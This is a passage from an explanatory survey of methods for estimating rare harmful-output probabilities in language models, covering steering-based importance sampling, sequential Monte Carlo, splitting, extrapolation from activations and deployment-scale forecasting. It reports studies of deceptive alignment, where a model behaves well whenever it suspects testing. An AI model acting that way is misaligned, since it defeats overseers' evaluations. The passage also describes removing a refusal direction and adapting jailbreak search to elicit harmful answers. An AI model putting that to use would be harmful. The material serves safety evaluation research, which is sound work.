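Angell and colleagues build their proposal model by activation steering, which changes a network's internal activations as it writes. For harmful requests, they use 128 harmful and 128 harmless examples to find a direction associated with refusing. The method is similar to the one Nazeri and colleagues used to find their "harmful" direction. Partly removing this direction from the activations makes the model refuse less. A stronger intervention produces more harmful answers, but it also moves the model further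 from the target, which makes the weights more uneven.

Two adjustments bring the steered model back towards the target. The first is mixing, which draws each token from a weighted average of the two models' probabilities. This guarantees that the proposal can produce anything the target can. It wouldn't fix the example with A and B, where the proposal model already produces B five times as often as the target does. The problem there is that it produces A 5,000 times as often.

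The second is switching, in which the steered model writes the first part of the answer and the target model writes the rest. The two probabilities are equal for each token after the switch, so only the opening affects the weight. In the 200-token case above, switching after 20 tokens would cut the weight from 17,000 to 2.7. Switching suits failures that depend on how the answer opens, for example on whether it starts with a refusal.

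The strength of the steering, the degree of mixing and the switching point are all adjustable. To choose them, Angell and colleagues use the cross-entropy method, which looks for the settings whose output distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the ideal proposal. They first draw a pool of $k$ outputs using random settings. For any candidate settings $\phi$, they then calculate

$$-\frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} w(x_i)\, h(x_i; c)\, \log q_\phi(x_i \mid c)$$

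and keep the settings with the lowest value. These are the settings that make the bad outputs in the pool most probable, with most emphasis on the ones the target model is most likely to produce. Testing another candidate takes no new samples, only one more pass over each output in the pool.

In the example, this score would correctly favor the proposal that produces B 10% of the time over the one that almost never does, provided the pool contains a B. If the pool contains only A's, the two proposals get the same score, since both produce A 40% of the time. The method therefore can't tune a proposal to cover a kind of failure that is missing from the pool.

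### What the saving amounts to

The main test used the same five models and 313 harmful requests as the repeated-sampling experiment. Angell and colleagues used 10% of the requests to choose one proposal per model, drew 1,000 outputs from it for each request, and compared the results with estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples. They report that importance sampling matched the ordinary estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For all five models, the chosen settings also gave lower error than the other steering strengths the researchers tried.

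A second test covered sycophancy and hallucination, using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each trait had 20 harmless but leading questions, such as one about the mating habits of an octopus that doesn't exist. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and an answer counted as bad if both scores were at least 50. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and it helped most with sycophancy, the rarer trait.

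These comparisons are convincing for failure rates around 1%, where the reference estimate is based on about 100 bad outputs. The paper also says that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000, but there the reference estimate is based on about one bad output and could easily be off by a factor of two or three. Agreement with it is therefore weak evidence that the method is accurate at such low rates.

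The comparison also left out every request that produced no harmful answers in 10,000 ordinary samples, which was about 82% of requests for Olmo-3-7B. This makes some of the remaining reference values too high. For example, a request with a true rate of one in 100,000 is included only if at least one of its samples is harmful, and its reference value is then at least one in 10,000, which is ten times the true rate.

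Below that level, there is nothing to check the estimates against. The $5 \times 10^{-12}$ estimate for Phi-4, mentioned at the start, could mean that the model almost never gives a harmful answer to that request. It could equally mean that the steered model produced only harmful answers in wordings Phi-4 would almost never use, and missed the likelier ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate for the same request was exactly zero, which can't be the true value at a temperature of 1. Since failing weights usually make an estimate too low, it is safer to treat such tiny estimates as "too rare for this method to measure".

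Researchers can check an estimator at such low probabilities by choosing events whose true probability can be found another way. Yang and colleagues did this for more than 300 events, such as a particular token appearing in the output. Some were as rare as one in a billion. They sample from a copy of the target model, which they train to produce the event while penalizing it for moving too far from the original. For token events with probabilities between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the computation used for training.

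That is a much bigger saving than 10 to 20 times, but the estimates are still rough. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 16) for events rarer than $10^{-7}$. The training also needs a smooth signal that rises as the model gets closer to the event, which is easier to define for a token than for harmful advice.

Both methods need full access to the target model because they alter its activations or weights and read its token probabilities. A steered model may also write strange text that the judge wrongly classes as harmful.

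### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Another way to find rare failures is to look for unfinished texts that are likely to end up bad. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) trains a second network to predict which ones will. Its prediction is called a twist, $\psi_t$. The ideal twist is proportional to the probability that the text so far will end up bad if the target model finishes it.

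In the toy example with the swear word, that probability is 0.0001 after "good", 0.01 after "total" and 1 after the swear word itself. Multiplying each by the probability of that first token and rescaling gives the ideal proposal's first-token probabilities, which are 79% for "total", 20% for the swear word and 1% for "good". With perfect twists, we could sample from the ideal proposal one token at a time in this way. Learned twists are approximate, so the outputs still need weights.

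The algorithm keeps $K$ unfinished texts and repeats three steps:

1. Add a token to each text, drawn from a proposal $q$.
2. Calculate a weight for each text:
$$w_t = \frac{p(x_t \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})}{q(x_t \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})} \cdot \frac{\psi_t}{\psi_{t-1}}$$
3. Draw $K$ texts from the current ones in proportion to their weights, so that promising texts get copied and unpromising ones tend to disappear.

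At the last token, the judge's verdict $h$ replaces the twist $\psi_t$. To estimate the bad-output probability, we average the weights at each step and multiply these averages together. The estimate is unbiased even if the twists are poor, because the twists cancel between one step and the next, leaving only the verdict.

In this framework, the bad-output probability is a normalizing constant: dividing the target model's probabilities for bad outputs by it makes them add up to one. Statisticians already had ways to bound such constants from both sides. For the lower bound, they average the logarithm of the estimate over many runs, which gives a value no higher than the logarithm of the true probability. The upper bound uses the same average, but each run must include one bad output drawn from the target model with the correct probabilities. The result is then at least as high as the logarithm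 of the true probability.

The example with A and B shows why the upper bound is useful. With 500 samples and no copying of texts, the lower bound is about 0.000087. For the upper bound, the genuine bad output is a B one time in five, so B appears in at least 20% of runs instead of 5%, which raises the bound to about 0.00012. The gap between the two bounds reveals a problem that usually wouldn't show up in the effective sample size.

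Both bounds hold for averages over many runs, so an estimate from a single run can fall on the wrong side of the true value. A bigger limitation is that the upper bound requires a genuine bad output, which means sampling from the target model until one appears. Zhao and colleagues note that this could take hundreds of thousands of samples in their own test. For a one-in-a-billion failure, the upper bound is impractical to compute.

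The test used TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, and counted a story as bad if a classifier gave it more than a 99% chance of being toxic. Importance sampling from the unmodified model generally found no such stories. Building learned twists into the proposal brought the upper and lower bounds nearly together, with orders of magnitude fewer samples than the unmodified model needed when twists only guided the copying. Copying promising texts then made no noticeable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from the better proposal. The second model in RePULSe is a learned proposal of this kind.

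### A comparison on equal budgets

Liu and colleagues tested both methods against their own, weighted ensemble sampling, which draws every token from the target model. At several points it sorts the unfinished texts into groups by how likely they seem to become bad outputs, and gives each group the same number of texts. If 5 of 100 texts look risky, the algorithm expands that group to 50 texts and cuts the other 95 to 50. The risky group keeps its total weight of 5%, so each of its texts counts for 0.1%. The estimate is unbiased however the texts are grouped.

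The table shows results for three kinds of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run. Each error is the difference between the average of five runs and a reference from 10,000 ordinary samples. The last column is the error that ordinary sampling would typically have with the same 5,120 samples, calculated from the formula for the relative error:

| Request | Reference rate | Steered proposal | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Weighted ensemble | Ordinary sampling (calculated) |
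|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 31% | 54% | 14% | 9% |
| Hate or harassment | 3.8% | 44% | 79% | 16% | 7% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 129% | 100% | 26% | 28% |

Weighted ensemble sampling did best of the three, but ordinary sampling would have done about as well or better, because these failures aren't rare. The results also aren't a good test of how well steering can work. For the first two requests, the steered proposal gave harmful answers 2.3% and 1.9% of the time, less often than Llama itself, so it evidently wasn't a worse model, perhaps because the budget was too small to tune it.

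A more informative test estimated the probability of a toxic story, which was about $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$. Both the steered proposal and the twisted one produced toxic stories about 45% of the time, or more than 6,000 per run. Yet over 40 runs, their estimates had a standard deviation of about $4 \times 10^{-5}$, three times the probability. Ordinary sampling with the same budget would have had a standard deviation of $2.9 \times 10^{-5}$. This looks like the A and B problem in a real model, because each run has thousands of bad outputs but a few huge weights determine the estimate. The best weighted ensemble settings reduced the standard deviation to $2.0 \times 10^{-5}$, which ordinary sampling would need about twice as many samples to match.

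A proposal tuned to one definition of a bad output can also fail when the definition changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity cut-off so that about seven times as many stories counted as bad, and reused the old samples. The estimates from the steered and twisted proposals were about 60% too low because neither had learned to produce the milder stories. The weighted ensemble estimates were off by 1% to 14%.

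### Rewriting one output many times

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* describes a method from statistical physics, Markov chain Monte Carlo, that doesn't need a proposal model. It starts with one ordinary output and keeps rewriting it. At each step, the algorithm picks a random point in the text and has the target model write a new ending from there. If the new version has a higher score on whatever is under study, it replaces the old one. If the score is lower, the new version replaces the old one with probability

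$$e^{\,b\,(s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}})}$$

where $s$ is the score and $b$ sets how strongly the process favors high scores. With $b = 0.1$, a version that scores 10 points lower still has a 37% chance of replacing the old one.

In the long run, this process produces each output $x$ with probability proportional to $p(x)\,e^{b\,s(x)}$. This distribution has the same form as the optimal policy under a KL penalty, with the score in place of the reward, but sampling from it requires no training. To recover the original probabilities, the researchers weight each output by $e^{-b\,s(x)}$ and estimate the normalizing constants by combining runs with different values of $b$. The token probabilities cancel, so the method needs only the model's outputs. It would work through an ordinary commercial interface that lets the user supply the start of an answer for the model to continue.

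The test used an 8-million-parameter version of TinyStories and a standard formula for the reading age of a text. The model is meant to write for small children, so a story that needs a university-level reader counts as a failure. The researchers compared the rewriting method with 4.2 million ordinary samples, using about 400 million tokens for each approach. The rewriting method could estimate the frequency of stories orders of magnitude rarer than ordinary sampling could measure, and its confidence intervals for rare stories were much narrower. But doubling the number of steps changed some of the estimates for the rarest stories by nearly their full value, so these are reliable to an order of magnitude at best.

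Many of the rare stories that scored as hardest to read were nonsense. One contained a name that repeated the syllable "ru" more than 50 times, which the formula treated as one very long word. The model gave some of these texts a surprisingly high probability.

The method needs a graded score. A yes-or-no judge gives all harmless outputs the same score, so the process moves among them at random until it happens to reach a bad one. The paper suggests using a proxy score that changes gradually, such as a count of suspicious words, but the proxy has to rise as the text gets closer to a real failure.

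The method also struggles to change how an output begins. In a 100-token output, only about 5% of the rewrites change any of the first five tokens, and those rewrites discard almost everything that made the old version score highly. This makes the method a poor fit for harmful requests, where the first few words often decide whether the model refuses. Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with known probabilities and got no hits for those rarer than about one in 100,000. They attribute this to the small edits, which make it hard to get from one kind of output to a very different one.

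## Estimating failures that only rare prompts trigger

A model can fail every time on a prompt that hardly anyone sends. Sampling more answers to ordinary prompts will never reveal such a failure, so the task is to estimate how often users send a prompt that triggers it.

Wu and Hilton turned this into a precise test problem in October 2024. Prompts come from a known distribution $D$, and the model $M$ always outputs its top-scoring token. The goal is to estimate how often one chosen token $t$, the target, comes out on top:

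$$\Pr_{c \sim D}\left[M(c) = t\right]$$

The experiments used eight prompt distributions and three small language models, with one, two and four layers. Each distribution draws the tokens of a prompt independently, so the prompts are mostly gibberish, such as random English words, fragments of Python code, or capital letters after "She screamed:".

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" ran about 4.3 billion prompts for each model and prompt distribution to measure how often each token was the model's top prediction. It then picked up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times per target, so ordinary sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero.

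### Searching for prompts that trigger the target

One approach is importance sampling, which draws prompts from a distribution that triggers the target more often and then reweights them. Wu and Hilton tried two ways of building that distribution.

The gradient method (independent token gradient importance sampling, or ITGIS) adjusts each position in the prompt separately:

1. Draw 256 prompts and run the model on them.
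2. Use the network's gradients to estimate how much each possible token $x$ at each position $i$ would raise the target's score. Call this $s_i(x)$.
3. Make the helpful tokens more likely by changing their original probabilities $p_i(x)$ to
$$q_i(x) \propto p_i(x)\, e^{s_i(x)/T}$$
4. Draw the next 256 prompts from the new distribution, and repeat until the budget runs out.
5. Add up the importance weights of all the prompts that triggered the target, and divide by the total number of prompts.

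The setting $T$ controls how strongly the search favors tokens that raise the target's score. At $T = 1$, a token that raises the score by 3 points becomes about 20 times as likely, before rescaling.

This method misses the effects of token combinations. If the target scores highly only when the last two tokens match, no single token looks helpful. The random-walk method (Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling, or MHIS) therefore scores whole prompts. It changes one token at a time and accepts or rejects each change so that high-scoring prompts turn up more often in the long run. Its suggested changes are based on Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding jailbreaks.

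Both methods have to find at least one triggering prompt. If they don't, their estimate is zero.

### Extrapolating from the model's activations

The other approach, activation extrapolation, runs the model on ordinary prompts, fits a probability distribution to the activations or token scores, and calculates how often the target would have the highest score under that distribution. It doesn't need a prompt that triggers the failure.

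The simplest version fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the top score, then calculates how often the target would have the top score.

Quadratic logit decomposition, or QLD, uses the last activations before the model computes its token scores. These form a list of 512 numbers for each prompt, and they fully determine which token wins. The method has four steps:

1. Record the activations for $n$ random prompts, and rescale them so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
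2. Find the direction in which the smallest change from the average would put the target on top.
3. Split each prompt's activations into a part $a$ along that direction and a remainder $b$.
4. Combine every $a$ with every $b$, including those from different prompts, and calculate the share of the $n^2$ combinations in which the target wins.

Suppose we run 1,000 prompts and the target wins only when $a$ is unusually high and $b$ is also favorable. Ten prompts have a high $a$ and ten others have a favorable $b$, so the target wins on none of them. But if we combine every $a$ with every $b$, the target wins in 10 × 10 = 100 of the million combinations, which gives an estimate of one in 10,000. The full budget of 65,536 prompts gives about 4.3 billion combinations, and sorting the values of $a$ lets us count the winning ones without checking each.

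The estimate is right only if $a$ and $b$ are independent, but rescaling makes them uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. If a high $a$ and a favorable $b$ never occur together in a real prompt, the true probability in the example is zero.

The saving also depends on how much each of the two parts matters. If they matter equally, about 1,000 prompts are enough to detect a one-in-a-million event. If only $a$ matters, recombining adds nothing, because the sample must still contain a high enough $a$.

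### Which method came out ahead

Squared error is a poor way to score these estimates. If the true probability is one in a billion, guessing one in a million gives a tiny squared error even though the guess is 1,000 times too high. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio between the true probability $p$ and the estimate $\hat{p}$:

$$\frac{p}{\hat{p}} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat{p}} - 1$$

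A perfect estimate scores zero. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4, so the penalty is larger for underestimates.

The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which the search methods often gave. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every estimate $x$ to $ax^c + b$, choosing $a$, $b$ and $c$ to minimize the loss for each method and prompt distribution. These are the average losses after the adjustment:

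| Model | Best constant guess | Bell curve | QLD | Gradient method | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Ordinary sampling would do as well as the constant guess, because the adjustment turns all its estimates of zero into the same number. Both search methods beat QLD on average, and the bell-curve method barely beat the constant guess. The random walk did best on the larger models, probably because their outputs depend more on combinations of tokens.

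Even the best results are rough. An estimate that was 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high would have a loss of 1.48.

Giving QLD many more prompts improved it only up to a point, and it remained worse than the search methods. More data would have fixed sampling noise, so the remaining error must come from the independence assumption.

The adjustment makes these results look better than they would be in practice, because choosing $a$, $b$ and $c$ requires the true probabilities. It especially helps methods that often return zero, since $b$ replaces each zero with a sensible guess.

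### Reaching a rare event in stages

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same models and prompts with a new estimator and a new loss. The estimator uses adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of fairly common steps. Earlier researchers had applied this method to image classifiers.

The method tracks the target's margin, which is its score minus the highest score of any other token. The target wins when the margin reaches zero. For a series of rising thresholds $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K = 0$, the probability is a product:

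$$\Pr[\text{margin} \ge 0] = \Pr[\text{margin} \ge L_1] \times \prod_{k=2}^{K} \Pr[\text{margin} \ge L_k \mid \text{margin} \ge L_{k-1}]$$

Here is an invented example with 100 sets of activations:

| Round | Threshold | Sets that reach it | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | 40 of 100 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −4 | 40 of 100 | 0.16 |
| 3 | −1.5 | 40 of 100 | 0.064 |
| 4 | 0 | 25 of 100 | 0.016 |

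After each round, the algorithm discards the sets below the threshold and copies the survivors until there are 100 again. It then moves each copy at random, rejecting any move that would take it below the threshold. Without these moves, the copies would stay identical and the next round would start with fewer distinct sets.

Parulekar and Liu used 2,000 sets and placed each threshold so that about 40% survived. Fifteen such rounds reach a probability of about one in a million, since $0.4^{15} \approx 10^{-6}$.

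The random moves also need a rule for which activations are plausible. Parulekar and Liu used a Student-t distribution, which resembles an ordinary bell curve but gives extreme values more probability. The choice mattered a lot for prompts made of random hexadecimal characters, where 11 of 12 test estimates were at least 1,000 times too low with an ordinary bell curve, compared with only one with the Student-t distribution.

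Splitting therefore still assumes that the 512 rescaled activation values are independent of each other, and it may reach combinations that no real prompt can produce.

### A loss that can handle zero

Parulekar and Liu's loss gives a finite penalty to an estimate of zero, so it doesn't require adjusting the estimates with the true probabilities. In its basic form, it is

$$p^{\alpha - 2} \int_{p}^{\hat{p}} \frac{t - p}{(t + \varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\, dt$$

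The integral adds up the error between the true probability and the estimate, giving more weight to small values of $t$. The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the weight finite at $t = 0$. The factor in front makes the loss depend almost entirely on the ratio between $\hat{p}$ and $p$, so a tenfold error gives about the same loss for common and rare targets.

The exponent $\alpha$ controls the balance between the two kinds of error. At 1.5, an estimate ten times too low costs the same as one ten times too high. At 2, underestimates cost more, and with $\varepsilon = 0$ the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability of one in a million and the values of $\varepsilon$ used in the paper, the penalties are:

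| Estimate | $\alpha = 1.5$ | $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |
| Zero | about 1,100 | about 3 million |

The penalty for returning zero is finite but very large, and its size depends on the choice of $\varepsilon$. If a method often returns zero, its average loss mostly reflects how often it does so.

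### Why the best method depends on the loss

These are the average losses over the eight prompt distributions:

| Model | $\alpha$ | Gradient method | Random walk | QLD | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 1.5 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 layers | 1.5 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 layers | 1.5 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 layer | 2 | 84,000 | 312,000 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 2 | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
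| 4 layers | 2 | 538,000 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

The search methods, which did best in Wu and Hilton's test, now rank last because nothing replaces their estimates of zero. QLD's results also improved when Parulekar and Liu corrected one of the small errors that Wu and Hilton had noticed in their code but expected not to matter.

Splitting has the lowest loss when overestimates and underestimates count equally, though it is nearly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. QLD has the lowest loss when underestimates count more. This is because QLD's estimates are usually too high, while splitting's are closer to the truth on average but occasionally far too low.

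A simplified example shows how this reverses the ranking. Method A's estimates are always 20 times too high, while method B's are exactly right for nine targets in ten and 100 times too low for the tenth. At $\alpha = 1.5$, B has the lower average loss, at 1.6 against 5.4. At $\alpha = 2$, A has the lower loss, at 2.0 against 9.4, because B's large underestimate on the tenth target raises its average.

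A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release might reasonably prefer A, because a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed danger. A would also be better for comparing two training methods if it overestimated both models' failure rates by the same factor, because the factor would cancel. But nobody has tested whether QLD's errors are that consistent across models.

Neither method is accurate enough to detect a modest improvement. Splitting's best average loss is 17, the same as if every estimate were wrong by a factor of about 110. A few very bad estimates probably account for much of that loss, but a developer wouldn't know which ones.

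The comparison also isn't on equal budgets, since splitting took 300 to 400 times as long per target as QLD and 3 to 7 times as long as the search methods. The reference values are uncertain for the rarest targets, because a one-in-a-billion event appears only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts. Splitting's advantage was mainly on the rarer targets, and when Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the fewest appearances, it no longer beat QLD on every model at $\alpha = 1.5$.

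### Why estimate what you can't find?

Wu and Hilton did their work at the Alignment Research Center, a group that studies theoretical approaches to AI safety. The center mainly wants to use these estimates in training, by training models to lower them. Adversarial training, the usual way to remove rare failures, has testers search for prompts that make a model fail and then trains the model on them. It can't directly remove a failure that the testers never find.

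Training a model to minimize its estimated failure probability generalizes adversarial training. When the estimate comes from importance sampling, the two are essentially the same, because lowering the estimate means training the model on the triggering prompts that the search found. Training could also lower an estimate based on activations, without anyone finding a triggering prompt. This would avoid the problem that ordinary training barely responds to failures missing from its batches.

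Wu and Hilton give an example where an output's probability is easy to estimate even though searching for a prompt that triggers it is hopeless. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into 256 bits that look random. If a model outputs the SHA-256 code of its prompt, finding a prompt that produces a particular code is practically impossible. But treating the output as random gives a good estimate of that code's probability, one in $2^{256}$.

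The Alignment Research Center's larger worry is deceptive alignment, in which a model with harmful aims behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested. The center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that such a model would probably misjudge its situation occasionally, so its estimated chance of causing a catastrophe would be higher than a harmless model's. Even a rough estimate could reveal this difference, because a harmless model would almost never carry out a complex harmful plan by accident.

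### Objections to the plan

The plan relies on a judge that can recognize a catastrophe. A capable model might find harmful actions that the judge always misses. False alarms are just as serious at such low rates, because an estimate of one in a trillion means little if the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in a billion. The center acknowledges both problems but has put more work into estimation, which it considers more likely to fail.

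Choosing the prompt distribution is also difficult. A deceptive model could fail only when a prompt contains something testers can't produce, such as the solution to an unsolved cryptographic puzzle. Any distribution the testers choose would give that solution a negligible probability, so even a perfect estimate of the failure rate would be close to zero. Yet the model would certainly fail once someone published the solution.

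Assuming independence can also produce huge errors. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a catastrophe that requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes only about three million samples, and multiplying them as if the conditions were independent gives $10^{-18}$. But if the conditions always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher.

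A related problem affects methods that model a network one layer at a time. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the prompt, and the next layer computes the same function again and checks that the answers match. The answers always match, but an estimator that keeps no record of how the first was computed would treat them as independent coin flips and put the chance of a match at 50%.

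No efficient method is likely to avoid all such errors, because accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary program is at least NP-hard and so probably infeasible in the worst case. The center hopes to avoid this problem by following a model's training from the start and recording the structure that training adds. The estimator would then need only as much information about the model as the training process used to build it. This goal is reasonable, but nobody has yet shown how to reach it for a language model.

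### From small networks to deployed models

The center has since turned to simpler networks, where it can prove results. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, with random weights and inputs. Their method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and approximates how each layer changes it, without running the network on any input.

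This can be simple for a single neuron. If its input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and it replaces negative values with zero, its average output is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.4. Deeper in the network, the distributions are no longer exact bell curves, so the method also tracks cumulants, which are numbers that describe a distribution's mean, spread and departure from a bell curve.

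One test estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold. The method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000, using about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples. Ordinary sampling would need more than six million samples to be as accurate.

Wu and colleagues also used such estimates to train one small network to imitate another. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, and the experiment didn't test whether the approach prevents rare failures. The method's guarantees hold only for random weights, and training adds structure that the calculation doesn't track. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes the group as "a long way" from training leading models this way.

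The experiments on language models are also very different from real use. A developer worried about one token could block it. Harmful answers usually take many tokens, and each token changes the activations that produce the next. QLD and splitting, as tested, depend on a single set of activations determining the outcome, so they can't estimate the probability of a long harmful answer without major changes.

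Real prompts are also a problem for the search methods, because importance weights require the probability of each prompt, which is unknown for user traffic. Wu and Hilton suggest generating the prompts with another language model, so that their probabilities could be computed. The estimate would then be less relevant to real traffic the less realistic the generated prompts were.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists handling real data and identifying the structure of trained networks among the missing pieces of the plan. On structure, it reports that the group doesn't yet fully understand a single nontrivial example.

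## Forecasting failures at deployment scale, and rates observed in use

A developer who tests 1,000 queries before a release needs to know what will happen when users send 100,000 or more. Even if users send the same kind of queries, the riskiest will probably be worse than any in the test. In February 2025, Jones and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, found that the highest bad-output probabilities tend to rise with the number of queries in a regular way that can be forecast.

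### Fitting a line to the riskiest queries

The forecast takes five steps:

1. Measure the bad-output probability $p$ of each test query.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one note the share $S$ of test queries that score at least that high. In a test of 1,000 queries, $S$ is 0.001 for the highest score and 0.01 for the tenth-highest.
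4. Fit a straight line, $\ln S = a\psi + b$, to these ten points.
5. To forecast the riskiest of $n$ queries, find the score at which the line gives $S = 1/n$, and convert it back to a probability with $p = e^{-e^{-\psi}}$.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the largest value approximately follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores belong to the Gumbel family, for which the share of queries above a score shrinks exponentially as the score rises, so the logarithm of that share falls in a straight line. They chose this family partly by analogy with the regular way models improve with more training, so the evidence for it is how well the forecasts work.

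Here is an invented example. A test of 1,000 queries finds a highest bad-output probability of $10^{-4}$ and a tenth-highest of $10^{-8}$, and the eight in between fall on the same line. Going from the top 1% of queries to the top 0.1% halves the exponent, from 8 to 4. The line assumes that every further tenfold increase in queries halves it again:

| Number of queries | Score of the riskiest | Its bad-output probability |
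|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.91 | $10^{-8}$ (from the test) |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | $10^{-4}$ (from the test) |
| 10,000 | −1.53 | 1% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | −0.83 | 10% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | −0.14 | 32% (forecast) |

No query in the test would fail more than once in 10,000 tries, but the forecast is that one of the next 100,000 queries will fail 10% of the time.

Ten values are not much to base a forecast on. If the tenth-highest probability had been $10^{-6}$ and the others had fallen on the new line, the exponent would shrink by only a third at each step, and the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 1.7% instead of 10%.

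The line also has no ceiling, so the forecast probability approaches 100% as the number of queries grows. If something about the model kept every query's probability below 5%, the forecast would eventually be far too high.

### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities from the line:

- The worst-query risk is the highest bad-output probability among $n$ queries. In the example, it is 10% for 100,000 queries.
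- The behavior frequency is the share of queries whose bad-output probability is above some threshold. With a threshold of 50%, the line in the example gives one query in 5.4 million.
- The aggregate risk, defined earlier, is the chance of at least one bad output when the model answers each of the $n$ queries once.

Simulating the deployment gives a forecast of the aggregate risk. Each simulated query gets a random rank. It then gets the matching probability from the test if its rank is within the test's range, or a probability from the line if its rank is beyond the top of that range. In the example, 100,000 queries produce 0.57 bad outputs on average, and the chance of at least one is about 44%.

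The total risk is much higher than the worst-query risk of 10%, because many less risky queries add to it and because the worst query is sometimes far riskier than forecast. A developer who looked only for queries that fail routinely would miss most of this risk.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main tests used 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and pathogens. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. The bad output was a fixed sentence containing the answer, because its probability can be calculated in one forward pass. The forecasts used between 100 and 1,000 of the queries.

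For comparison, the researchers also fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries, which they call the log-normal method. Its forecast of the extremes depends mostly on ordinary queries. The table converts the average errors, which the paper gives in powers of ten, into factors:

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 47 | 235 |
| Behavior frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
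| Aggregate risk (1,000 test queries) | 19 | 330 |

A minority of very bad misses account for much of the factor-of-47 error. The forecast of the worst-query risk was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. For behavior frequency, where the bad output was a single keyword within the fixed sentence, averaging the forecasts from many test sets reduced the error to a factor of 2.4, but a developer would usually have only one test set.

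The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, and the log-normal method 72% of the time. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, so the Gumbel-tail method tends to overestimate. Overestimating is the safer error before a release, but in a related experiment the overestimates grew as the forecasts reached further ahead.

A second set of tests used ordinary prompts instead of attempts to extract dangerous information. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions, such as whether it would resist a temporary shutdown, under 100,000 different sets of background instructions. The researchers forecast how often the instructions would lead it to prefer the misaligned answer, using only test sets in which that never happened. The average error was a factor of 11, compared with about 12,500 for the log-normal method. But neither method was clearly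 better at forecasting average scores over groups of ten questions.

A model can word harmful advice in many ways, so a fixed sentence represents it poorly. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku in which any answer containing a certain keyword counted as bad. They sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries. Their forecasts of the worst-query risk were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with a factor of 3 for assuming that no later query would be worse than the riskiest test query. The method forecast 75% of the cases in which a later query produced bad answers more than half the time but no test query had.

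These errors are smaller partly because the failures were more common. A sample of 100 to 500 answers per query is too small to measure a probability far below 1%, so the errors could hardly be as large as a thousandfold.

All the experiments drew the later queries from the same source as the test queries. Real users change what they ask, and attackers adapt to the model's answers. The forecasts also covered at most three orders of magnitude, while 1,000 test queries and ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages are more than six apart. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far, but checking this would have required millions to billions of queries.

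### Rewording a request

A test can also mislead if it includes only one wording of each request. The Phi-4 request mentioned at the start, which became far riskier when reworded, was one of 309 harmful requests in an experiment by Angell and colleagues. They had Grok-3, a model from the company xAI, write 25 rewordings of each request, then estimated the bad-output probability of every version by importance sampling. Many requests showed similarly large changes, including this one about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes:

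| Model | Original wording | Worst of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
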